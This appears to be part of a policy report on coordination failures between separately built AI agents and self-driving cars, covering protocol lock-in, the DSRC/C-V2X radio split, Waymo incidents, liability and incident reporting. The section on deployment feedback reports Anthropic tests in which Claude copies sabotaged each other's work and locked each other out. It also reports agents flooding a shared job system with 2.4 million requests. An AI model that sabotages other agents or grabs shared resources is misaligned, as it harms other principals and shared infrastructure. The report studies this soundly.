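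A2A makes such tests easier to arrange because it hides each agent's internals. A firm can let a rival test against its agent over the network without revealing the model, much as inverter makers hand over black-box simulations. The firm would still need to supply a test copy that doesn't send real lorries.

Research contests show how to score an agent with unfamiliar partners. From 2013 the robot football competition RoboCup held drop-in games, in which robots programmed by different universities formed teams without rehearsing. The organisers rated each robot by its teams' goal differences and by judges' marks, much like the test Stone and colleagues had proposed. Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, from 2021, places trained agents in simulated groups with others they have not met. The language-model studies in Section 2 did the same with small games. There appear to be no public results of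 this kind for commercial agents doing commercial jobs with competitors' agents. An event modelled on IHE could produce them if it kept IHE's rule of three partners, chose the partners at random and required many runs with each.

### What governments have begun

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. This work could help a retailer's agent verify that another agent really represents a haulier, but NIST's early plans gave less attention to whether the two agents mean the same thing by "Friday".

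*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026), a broader analysis commissioned by the Australian government, sorts deployments of language-model agents by how much governance the agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In *open environments*, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. For each risk, the framework identifies who can act. Reid and colleagues find that the available controls become harder for a single firm to apply alone from one tier to the next.

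The tiers fit the cases in earlier sections well, although the framework is meant only for language-model agents. A warehouse owner with one fleet controller has singular governance, and the drone operators near Dallas have a federated system. The retailer and the haulier could be in either of the last two tiers. If they met on a freight exchange, its operator could require every agent to pass tests with three others before joining, and could suspend any updated agent until it passed again. If the retailer's agent found the haulier's card on the web, no one would have the authority to require a test.

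In their framework, Reid and colleagues synthesize existing research but do not recommend policies. Their proposed controls depend on filling gaps they list, including joint evaluation of multiple agents and standards for agent identity.

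## How standards compete and lock in

A freight exchange could require every agent on it to use one protocol, but nobody can do this on the open web, so each firm picks one partly by guessing what its future partners will pick. These choices involve a *network effect*, meaning that a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more users adopt it. The EH.net article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it.

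A network effect pulls firms towards a common standard. This helps them work together, but the standard may be a poor one. It can then be hard to leave because of *lock-in*, the state in which the burden of changing a standard outweighs what any single user can gain from the change.

### How early chance picks a winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), showing that random early events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the best. The details below follow an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

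Firms arrive one at a time and each adopts technology A or B for good. A firm's payoff is its own preference plus a term that grows with the number of earlier adopters:

payoff from A = *a* + *r* × (number already using A)

payoff from B = *b* + *r* × (number already using B)

Half the firms are type R, which prefers A, and half are type S, which prefers B. They arrive in random order. Suppose each firm values its preferred technology at 10 and the other at 7.5, and *r* is 1.

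| Arrival | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | Users of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | S | 8.5 | 10 | B | 1, 1 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 8.5 | A | 2, 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 8.5 | A | 3, 1 |
| 5 | S | 10.5 | 11 | B | 3, 2 |
| 6 | R | 13 | 9.5 | A | 4, 2 |
| 7 | R | 14 | 9.5 | A | 5, 2 |
| 8 | S | 12.5 | 12 | A | 6, 2 |
| 9 | S | 13.5 | 12 | A | 7, 2 |

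The eighth firm prefers B but adopts A, because A's lead of three users outweighs its preference. Every later firm also adopts A, so the lead keeps growing. If two more S firms had arrived early, B could have taken the market instead. Until one technology leads by three, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. Reaching a lead of three takes nine arrivals on average, and each technology has an even chance of getting there first. If R firms gave up on A only when B led by six, A would win two times in three.

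A small subsidy has no effect after that point. The tenth firm, if it is of type S, gets 14.5 from A and 12 from B, so it would choose A even with a subsidy of 2 for choosing B. The subsidy needed rises by 1 with each new user of A. Arthur notes that a subsidy large enough to work could swing the whole market to B.

The worse technology can also win in this model, even though each firm picks the option with the higher payoff when it arrives. Suppose each earlier user adds 1.2 to the payoff from B but still only 1 to the payoff from A. With the same order of arrivals, all nine firms make the same choices as before. But once a technology has 13 users, every firm, including those that started out preferring A, would get a higher payoff from B than from A with the same number of users.

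Arthur gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can choose either side of the road. A dog running into the road might settle which side everyone ends up driving on.

The model assumes that firms never switch technologies and that the benefit of extra users never levels off, and both assumptions matter for software. Arthur points out that if the benefit does level off, both technologies can survive side by side. His firms also consider only the users a technology already has. In the 1989 article, he finds that lock-in can get worse when firms try to predict what others will choose.

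### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed case of bad lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal type bars from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. Later designs removed the jamming problem, and some had layouts David considers more sensible, but by the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on QWERTY.

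David gives three reasons why the industry settled on QWERTY. A typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout. Each additional QWERTY typist or machine made QWERTY cheaper for the next employer or trainee. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was cheap, so makers adapted their machines to the typists. He concludes that competition fixed the industry on the wrong system. His evidence that it was wrong came mainly from US Navy tests in the 1940s, which reported that retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days.

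Liebowitz and Margolis challenged that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again in a magazine article, *Typing Errors* (1996). They found a copy of the Navy study held by a group that promoted Dvorak's keyboard. The study reported that 14 typists sped up by 75 per cent after retraining on Dvorak's layout, while 18 typists given more QWERTY practice sped up by 28 per cent. But it measured the two groups differently, which nearly halved the QWERTY group's reported gain. A later researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

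In a government-commissioned test in the mid-1950s, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout. They then improved more slowly than a matched group that kept practising on QWERTY. Two small studies from the 1970s found that typists were about as fast on Dvorak's layout as on QWERTY after roughly 100 hours of training. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of typing contests in 1888 and 1889 in which typists on a rival machine did very well, so QWERTY had faced real competition.

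Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the facts about typing speed, but the two sides also disagree about what would count as a bad lock-in.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, distinguish three ways an early choice can persist. It may do no harm, it may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known, or it may be an error that people could have avoided because a better option was known and worth its cost. They count only an avoidable error as a market failure, and the cost must include the expense of running any policy that would correct it.

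David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, sets a lower standard of proof. In his view, a historian has to show that several stable outcomes were possible and that something unrelated to their long-run merits decided between them. To claim that the market probably failed, the historian must also show that feedback among users kept prices from guiding people to the best outcome. David considers it circular to argue that companies with thousands of typists would have switched if a better keyboard existed, because this assumes that markets correct the failures in dispute. He also sees no reason why only his side should have to measure the loss.

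Later work has not settled the matter. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, reports probability tests that strongly support David's account, but Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that the layout and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. Both findings could be true if the layout suited the first machines and stayed in use after they were gone. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Hossain and Morgan found in 2009 that laboratory markets did not stay with an inferior product.

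For separately built AI systems, the stricter test is too narrow because it can count harm to outsiders only if somebody measures it. A poor keyboard slows the typist who uses it, but a car's software can harm pedestrians who had no say in choosing it. David's test is too easy to meet. A rule about which side of the road to drive on passes the first part, because chance could have decided between two stable outcomes, even though neither side is worse.

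### Two car radios that cannot exchange messages

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio has the opposite problem, in that a standard exists but hardly anyone adopts it. A car with this radio broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second, so that other cars can warn their drivers of a vehicle the drivers can't see. Cars might one day use the same link to agree who goes first in a standoff.

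Cars can send messages directly to each other using either of two radio standards. DSRC (dedicated short-range communications) derives from Wi-Fi, and each radio listens and transmits when the channel is quiet. C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything) derives from mobile phones but can send these messages without a phone network. Its radios share a clock, usually taken from satellites, divide time into one-millisecond slots, and reserve slots for later messages. The two standards also turn data into radio waves differently. As a result, a DSRC receiver picks up C-V2X transmissions only as noise, and vice versa, even when both cars are sending much the same information.

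In 1999 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for road safety and chose Dedicated Short-Range Communications (DSRC) as the technology. The FCC's *Modernizing the 5.9 GHz Band* (2020) says carmakers and road agencies had barely deployed it two decades later.

Arthur's formula helps explain why. A car radio has almost no value to its first buyer, because it works only when the other car has one too. If 10 per cent of cars carry compatible radios, both cars have one in only 1 per cent of random encounters. At 50 per cent, the figure is 25 per cent. A buyer who spends the same money on radar gets its full benefit immediately.

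A mandate would have solved this. In December 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed requiring the radios in new cars, based on DSRC but allowing other technologies that could work with it. By then the mobile phone industry was promoting C-V2X. The agency never finalized the rule and withdrew the proposal in 2023.

The FCC acted first, voting on 18 November 2020 to open the lower 45 megahertz to indoor use by Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices and reserve the upper 30 for C-V2X. Three commissioners approved and two concurred (FCC, 2020). Two transport associations challenged the reallocation of the 45 megahertz in court and lost in 2022.

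The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) sets the final technical rules for C-V2X and phases out the older technology, DSRC. The FCC stopped issuing DSRC licences in February 2025, and under FCC (2024), holders can renew existing ones only until 14 December 2026. Owners get no compensation. Utah's transport department told the FCC that it could not switch off its in-vehicle DSRC units remotely and planned to replace them at night.

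Europe nearly chose the Wi-Fi version instead. In March 2019 the European Commission adopted a rule based on it. The European Parliament let the rule stand in April, but national governments blocked it in July after phone companies and some carmakers objected that it would shut out the cellular version. Volkswagen nevertheless began fitting Wi-Fi-based radios to its Golf soon afterwards. China reserved 20 megahertz of spectrum for the cellular version in 2018 and has based its programme on that version.

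The split between regions does limited harm to safety, since few cars drive from Germany to China. It mostly raises costs for manufacturers, who need different radios for different markets. A split within one region is worse for safety. European rules still allow both radio standards, so a Volkswagen Golf may share a junction with a car whose signals it cannot receive.

The United States has a single technology, C-V2X, but few cars use it. The FCC wrote in late 2024 that C-V2X deployment was only just beginning. ITS America welcomed the new rules in *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) because they let road agencies and companies move beyond temporary waivers. As of 2026, no federal rule requires carmakers to install the radios, so buyers still have as little reason to want one as they did in 1999.

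### What the delay cost

The FCC expected its 2020 decision to bring $17.2 billion of benefits between 2022 and 2025, and thought $500 million was probably too high an estimate of the cost. These figures are of little use for judging how much the delay harmed road safety, because the FCC counted only the expense of moving from one radio to the other as a cost and left out crashes that a working system might have prevented.

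The road safety regulator had estimated in its proposal that the radios could save roughly 1,000 lives a year once nearly all cars had them, which would take decades. If carmakers had followed the proposed schedule from 2021, they would have fitted radios to half of new cars in the first year, three quarters in the second and all of them after that. With about 15 million new cars a year and 280 million on the road, some 28 per cent of cars would have had a radio by the end of 2026, and both cars in an encounter would have had one about 8 per cent of the time. If the number of lives saved each year rises in proportion to the share of encounters where both cars have a radio, the mandate would have saved about 180 lives in total by then.

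A one-year delay moves the whole build-up back by a year, so in the long run one year of the full benefit is lost. By the regulator's figure, ten years of delay would lead to up to 10,000 additional deaths, most of them decades from now.

That is an upper limit, and critics of the reserved band would put the true figure far lower. FCC (2024) argues that radar, lidar and cameras already do many of the jobs planned for the radios, such as emergency braking and lane-merging alerts. But these sensors need a line of sight, so they can't replace a radio at a blind corner. Consumer groups, in comments published by New America (2020), said that keeping the whole band for cars would impose high costs on consumers for little foreseeable return.

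The Institute of Transportation Engineers warned that the remaining 30 megahertz would probably leave no room for advanced uses, including messages that coordinate manoeuvres between vehicles. Two automated taxis facing each other on a narrow street would need such messages. The FCC answered that 30 megahertz was enough for basic safety and invited the industry to test the limits of that spectrum.

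### The contest among agent protocols

Protocols for AI agents have moved to common ownership quickly. IBM started its Agent Communication Protocol in early 2025 and merged it that summer into Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google had already given to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In December 2025 Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Neither protocol has to displace the other, because MCP connects agents to tools and data and A2A connects them to each other.

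Foundation ownership makes it harder for the original company to change the terms once others depend on the protocol. But the companies that pay the fees and supply the engineers still have the most influence over the next version, and a small haulier will seldom attend the meetings.

The adoption figures come from parties with an interest in them. The Linux Foundation hosts A2A and publishes the count of its supporters, and an organisation can support a protocol without running any agents that use it. When Anthropic handed over MCP, it reported more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main programming libraries. An automated build may download a library again each time it runs, so downloads far exceed users. Such announcements can still affect which protocol wins. David pointed out that a system might win just because buyers expected it to, which gives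 every sponsor a reason to publish large numbers early.

Payment standards are less settled. In 2025, Coinbase launched x402, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol, OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol. They overlap only partly. x402 focuses on small automatic payments for web services, Google's protocol on proving that a person authorised a purchase, OpenAI and Stripe's on the checkout between an assistant and a shop, and Visa's on showing the shop that an agent is genuine.

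A shop can support several of these protocols at once, unlike the firms in Arthur's model, which pick one technology for good. PayPal, for example, backed both Google's protocol and the one from OpenAI and Stripe within two months. Supporting several makes it less likely that one protocol will win early and completely, but it also gives shops more code to maintain. If the protocols require different proof of consent, a shop that accepts either kind is only as safe as the weaker one.

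David observed that typewriters changed to suit typists because retraining the typists was harder, and the same may apply to agent protocols. Message formats are easy to change, so if agent protocols lock in, the cause will more likely be what surrounds them, such as contracts, certification schemes and the tendencies that models acquire from training on one format.

### Standardising early or late

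Arthur's model gives a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose B's payoff rises by 1.2 with each user, and 100 firms adopt a standard before a firm that prefers B arrives. If all 100 use B, the newcomer gets 130. If all 100 use the inferior A, it gets 107.5. If they have split evenly, it does best by choosing B and gets 70. Compared with everyone using B, the newcomer is 22.5 worse off under a poor common standard and 60 worse off under a split.

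That favours standardising early, but only because each additional user adds a lot of value and A is still useful, just less so than B. If a payment protocol let forged approvals through, each new user would add to the harm, and a market split between protocols would limit the damage.

The case for early agreement is strongest when the options are equally good. For example, when two agents' bookings clash, it makes no difference whether the rule moves the later one or the earlier one. Waiting can't reveal a better rule and only allows more clashes. There is more reason to wait before standardizing how an agent proves that its owner approved a purchase, because some methods are much safer than others and experience will help to show which. A standards body could settle the first kind of rule now and leave the second open for longer.

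The DSRC radio worked, although its history is sometimes told as a warning against choosing a standard too early. The FCC chose the technology in 1999 but gave no one a reason to be the first to install it. The proposed mandate that would have done so came 17 years later, when a rival cellular version was ready. Had the mandate come in 2005, the cellular version would have had to work with the DSRC radios already in cars or stay out of the band.

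### Gateways and versions

A *gateway* is a device or program that translates between two standards. A roadside unit with both kinds of radio could receive a DSRC message and resend it as C-V2X, since the contents are nearly the same. This would add a short delay and help only near the unit. It is no longer an option in the United States, because the FCC refused to set aside 10 megahertz for DSRC even during the transition. The FCC reasoned that doing so would deprive C-V2X operators of spectrum and then force another round of changes when the transition ended.

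Gateways weaken lock-in. In the first version of Arthur's example, suppose a gateway gives users of each technology 80 per cent of the benefit they would get if the other's users had chosen the same technology. A firm that prefers B now gives it up only when A leads by 13 users instead of three. The average wait before one technology takes over grows from nine arrivals to 169, which gives firms much more time to find out which is better. With a perfect gateway, which provides the full benefit, neither technology ever takes over.

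Translation between agent protocols is rarely perfect. If one protocol has a field for the hour of delivery and the other has only a date, a gateway translating between them must drop the hour in one direction and invent it in the other. Inventing the hour carries the same risk as an agent guessing the value of a compulsory field.

A new version of a standard doesn't split its users if old and new products can still work together. The newer Wi-Fi standard for cars, 802.11bd, is designed to exchange messages with the older radios. The 5G form of C-V2X can't exchange messages with the 4G form, so a car needs both to communicate with users of each. Crowell & Moring's *Automobile Manufacturers and Technology Companies Push FCC to Accelerate the Adoption* reports that a carmakers' association asked the FCC in September 2024 to keep its rules flexible enough for the technology to continue evolving.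 That flexibility could leave a car that stays on the road for 15 years or more with no other radios to communicate with.

Agent software is easier to update than hardware, so the main difficulty is deciding when to drop an old version. If each firm decides alone, it will keep the old version as long as any important partner uses it, and its partners will do the same. A shared end date, like the FCC's for DSRC, solves this problem, but somebody has to have the authority to set it, and the owners of the old equipment pay for the change.

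## Whether deployment feedback and market incentives will fix it

Companies may correct their products even where no authority can impose a rule, because clashes between systems cost them money. Correcting a system after release in response to incidents, complaints, lost sales or liability is called *deployment feedback*. Sceptics about miscoordination expect it to remove most failures between separately built systems without a planned standard.

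### The sceptics' case

When self-driving taxis from two companies jam at a narrow gap, both companies lose fares, and if the cars collide, both pay for repairs. Neither company gains from the jam, whereas a factory that pollutes a river may gain by continuing. Once one taxi company notices the pattern, it has a reason to change its software or contact the other.

Krier makes an ambitious version of this argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal if bargaining were easy. It seldom is, so governments impose blunt rules instead, but Krier thinks AI agents could make it almost effortless. In one example, a delivery lorry's agent encounters a "clean air fee" for a street where a child has asthma, and works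 out at once whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the other residents' agents drop their prices to clear the way. Krier is writing about harms such as fumes and noise rather than clashing conventions, but agents that could do all this could presumably also agree which car backs up.

Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to recede as agents improve (Section 1), and some newer evidence is consistent with this. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without being told about the others. Every model tested began by sabotaging the other copies' work. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended in a lockout or never settled. This evidence is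 indirect, because the three instructions were incompatible, which makes this conflict rather than miscoordination, and all the agents were Claudes. Anthropic also found that its strongest models often locked the others out before making peace. It concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, which agrees with the mixed results in Section 2.

Sceptics can also argue that software is quick to repair, since a company can send a correction to a whole fleet overnight. They can add that successful standards often emerge after a technology is already in use. Anthropic and Google each released an agent protocol and later handed it to a foundation, whereas the radio technology for cars that the FCC chose in 1999 was hardly ever installed.

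### The honking taxis

On 28 July 2024, Waymo taxis began honking at one another in the San Francisco car park where they wait and recharge, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. The noise woke people in the flats next door, sometimes before dawn. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Just Auto said the company had recently added a feature that made a car honk if another came too close while reversing towards it. The honk warns careless drivers on a street, but it went off repeatedly in a car park crowded with Waymos.

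Waymo changed the software at least twice, but the honking stopped only for a while and then came back. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived nearby, had set up a 24-hour livestream of the car park, which drew viewers from as far away as Europe. On 19 August Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, joined the stream to apologise. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that Waymo had by then updated all the taxis to solve the problem.

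This is a good case for the sceptics. The repair took about three weeks and needed no standard or regulator. But Waymo had written the software of every car involved, so its engineers could find out why one car honked and why another was reversing, and could change either behaviour. Even so, their early attempts failed. Pena (2024), in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*, reports that the company would love a feature that identifies other Waymos. Such a feature would help little when a Waymo meets a rival's car, because Waymo's engineers can't look up what that car will do next.

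The honking was also easier to fix than a standoff. Waymo could have stopped its cars from honking in car parks regardless of who owned the other cars, but when two cars meet at a narrow gap, the right fix for one depends on what the other will do.

### Six conditions for feedback

Feedback after release works best under these conditions:

- The systems meet often enough for failures to show up.
- Somebody notices the failures.
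- The people who notice can find the cause.
- The cost falls on someone who can make the repair.
- The harm done in the meantime is tolerable.
- The partners stay the same for long enough that a repair remains valid.

The car park case met nearly all of these conditions, except that the harm fell on the neighbours, who lost sleep while the taxis recharged as usual. Tung's livestream made the neighbours' problem embarrassing for Waymo.

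### How many encounters it takes

Two makes of car that meet *n* times without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/*n* per meeting, at 95 per cent confidence. If they fail with probability *p* each time they meet, the chance of *n* meetings without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) and falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. The figures for drone flights in Section 8 and agent tests in Section 10 are based on the same limit.

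Deployment feedback tends to remove common failures and leave rare ones. Suppose two makes of self-driving car meet at narrow gaps 1,000 times a day and fail once per million encounters. Failures would be 1,000 days apart on average, and the chance of a full year without one would be about 69 per cent. After such a year, the companies could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 122,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million encounters without a failure, or more than eight years. If the cars instead failed once in every 100 encounters, there would be about ten failures a day, and engineers would probably notice within a day.

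Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. If each of the 45 pairs among ten makes met 1,000 times a day and failed once per million meetings, there would be about 16 failures a year in all. That would hardly matter if the failures were short traffic jams, but it would if they were head-on collisions. Each company would see only about three of them, mostly with different partners, and could easily treat each as a one-off.

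Pooling all the companies' records would help if the pairs shared a fault. If only one pair had the fault, the pooled rate would be one failure in 45 million encounters, which would look excellent even though that pair's failure rate was 45 times the average.

Updates reduce the evidence further. If either company changes its software every month, each combination of versions meets about 30,000 times. A fault that occurs once per million encounters then has a 97 per cent chance of not appearing before the next version arrives, and the next version may well contain it too. Encounters with earlier versions still count as evidence when an update has nothing to do with giving way, but retraining a learned system to see better at night might also change how readily the car enters a gap.

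Simulation can quickly produce millions of encounters between two companies' cars, but only if each company has a current copy of the other's software. The copy could be a black box, like the inverter makers' models. Competing car companies have little reason to share such copies voluntarily.

Some failures also do their damage before anyone can react. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Repairs can take years to reach every user. After the Überlingen accident of 2002, airlines in Europe had until 2015 to install the corrected collision-avoidance logic.

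### Finding the cause

Reid and colleagues note that language-model agents do especially well at programming, where a machine can check the result and errors surface quickly. They do worse in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the work. Mistakes between two firms' agents can also be slow to surface. The retailer and the haulier in Section 10 would not have learned that their agents read "by Friday" differently until the lorry failed to appear, and each firm could then have blamed the other's incompetence.

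Engineers may also observe a failure without knowing which side caused it. Hammond and colleagues describe a related difficulty in training, called *credit assignment*, in which it can be unclear whose action led to a good or bad result when several agents learn at once. After a standoff, each taxi company has a full recording of what its own car detected and planned, but only the outward movements of the other car. It may therefore struggle to tell whether the other car stopped to give way or because a sensor failed.

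### Two corrections that cancel out

Suppose a car from company A and a car from company B both enter a narrow gap and brake just in time. Each company reviews its own car's recording, decides that its car should have given way, and releases a fix the same week.

| Week | A's cars | B's cars | Result | What each company concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advance | Advance | Emergency braking | Its own car was too pushy |
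| 2 | Yield | Yield | Neither car moves | Its own car was too timid |
| 3 | Advance | Advance | Emergency braking | Its own car was too pushy |

Either correction would have worked if the other company had done nothing. The two networks in Section 6 that kept switching routes at the same moment had the same problem, and irregular timing helps in both cases. If each company has an even chance of changing its cars in any given week, there is a 50% chance each week that exactly one of them does, and the two makes become compatible after two weeks on average.

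Real companies would probably stop at the second row rather than keep repeating this loop, because a standstill is much less damaging to them than a near-collision. Feedback of this kind replaces crashes with blockages, as the safety layer ARGUS did in Section 3.

Even the good outcome, in which A's cars always yield and B's always advance, breaks down when a third make, C, is added. C's cars will deadlock with A's if they yield and risk a collision with B's if they advance. Fixed habits also fail between two cars of the same make. Every maker's cars need to follow the same rule, and that rule has to depend on the situation, for example by giving priority to whichever car is further into the gap. Companies might adopt a common rule by imitating one another, but they would do so only by luck if each corrected its own cars from its own recordings.

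### When outsiders pay

If two taxis in a standoff block a street for five minutes with twenty cars queued behind them, the 22 vehicles lose 110 minutes in total, of which the taxis lose 10. If preventing the standoff would cost the companies the equivalent of 50 lost minutes, it would be worthwhile for the street as a whole but not for the companies.

Among outsiders, emergency services have the most to lose. At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, after a shooting outside a bar in Austin, a Waymo car stood across the road while an ambulance was trying to reach the scene. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) reports that the shooting killed three people and injured more than a dozen. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes footage in which the car inches forward without clearing the way. An officer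 appears to talk to the company through the car's speaker, then gets in and drives it away. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room.

Robert Luckritz, chief of the local ambulance service, said his crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes". John Nohinek, a lawyer whose firm follows cases against driverless cars, asked what would happen next time.

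Only one automated vehicle was involved in this incident, but it illustrates who could be harmed if two companies' products clashed. The people waiting for the ambulance were not Waymo's customers, so they could not punish the company by taking another taxi. Luckritz said his service was already in touch with Waymo about its concerns, so some feedback did reach the company, but under Texas law the city can only ask the company to act. Similar complaints date back to at least 2023, when, according to Land Line, Cathy Chase, who heads a road safety group, told a congressional hearing about driverless vehicles blocking police officers and firefighters in San Francisco.

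Krier's answer for outsiders is that their agents could instantly form a coalition and bargain as a group. The twenty drivers in the queue could pay one of the taxis to reverse. But both taxis would have to receive, trust and act on that offer, which requires the common channel they lacked.

Feedback works better when the buyer is also the one harmed by failures. A warehouse owner loses money when robots block an aisle, and also decides which robots to order next. The car industry, which runs many such sites, helped write the VDA 5050 standard.

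### Making companies liable

Courts could make companies pay for the harm their products do to outsiders, but Hammond and colleagues see two difficulties. Liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, and there is little case law on what developers and users should expect of AI agents. When several agents contribute to a harm, it may also be unclear how to divide the responsibility.

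They suggest that an existing doctrine, *joint and several liability*, could help with the division. It lets an injured person claim the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties, which can then try to recover a share from the others. A pedestrian who lost $100,000 in a collision between cars made by A and B could claim all of it from A, and A would have to seek B's share from B.

Reasonable care is the harder part, because both companies may have taken it even though their cars' conventions clashed. It is sensible for a car to creep forward when the other seems to be waiting, and both cars may do so at once. If neither company was careless, the pedestrian might recover nothing. Courts could judge care more easily if there were an accepted rule for the gap, or an accepted test with other makes, because a company that had ignored it would struggle to show it had been careful. Liability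 is therefore more useful for enforcing an existing convention than for creating one.

*Strict liability*, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, would give both makers a reason to prevent the collision, though each would still prefer the other to change its cars. Few people will sue over smaller harms, such as a five-minute wait in a queue.

### Reporting incidents

Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to undersupply tools for incident reporting and monitoring, and suggest that this may justify government support. Companies have little incentive to publish their failures, because doing so is embarrassing and gives competitors useful information for free.

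Public registers of AI incidents depend on what becomes known. OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024) is an entry in a monitor that gathers incidents from news coverage. The honking was included because it had drawn attention around the world. Two taxis that blocked each other for ten minutes on a street without a camera probably wouldn't be included.

A useful report on a clash would record each system's software version, how it classified the situation, and what it predicted the other would do. Each company would hold half of this information. Hammond and colleagues note that commercial sensitivity could keep developers from testing their agents together, and propose that governments help to coordinate, for instance through AI safety institutes. An agency could also collect both halves of each incident report in confidence and publish only the patterns.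 In the example with ten makes, it would see all 16 failures a year instead of three. There is a precedent in American aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and controllers since the 1970s.

### Regulation and the advantage of incumbents

Regulators can press a company to correct a fault before anyone is hurt. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened a preliminary investigation after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a voluntary software recall in December. It said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

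In that case, the law already specified what the car should have done, and one company could make it comply. When cars from two companies block each other at a gap, both may have followed the rules, so the regulator has no obvious company to ask for a recall until it decides which car should have yielded.

Krier objects to such decisions, arguing that top-down rules stifle innovation and that special interests learn to exploit them. The worry is reasonable, because an established company can lobby for a rule that matches what its cars already do, or for an approval process that only a large firm can afford. If approval cost $2 million, it would add $40 to each car in a fleet of 50,000 and $4,000 to each car in a fleet of 500.

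Having no rule can also favour incumbents. The largest fleet's behaviour then becomes the convention by default, newcomers have to work it out from the outside, and the large company can change it without telling anyone. Lock-in makes that behaviour hard to correct. Hammond and colleagues think minimum interoperability standards could be crucial to avoiding lock-in.

How much a rule keeps newcomers out depends largely on what it requires. A rule such as "the car further into the gap goes first" is free to use and lets every maker build its cars as it likes, although makers would still need a fallback for ties. A compulsory message format owned by one company, or a long approval process, would be a much bigger barrier. A rule could also expire after five years unless the regulator renewed it. By then, two makes that met 1,000 times a day would have about 1.8 million encounters on record, and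 the incumbents would have to defend the rule with those figures.
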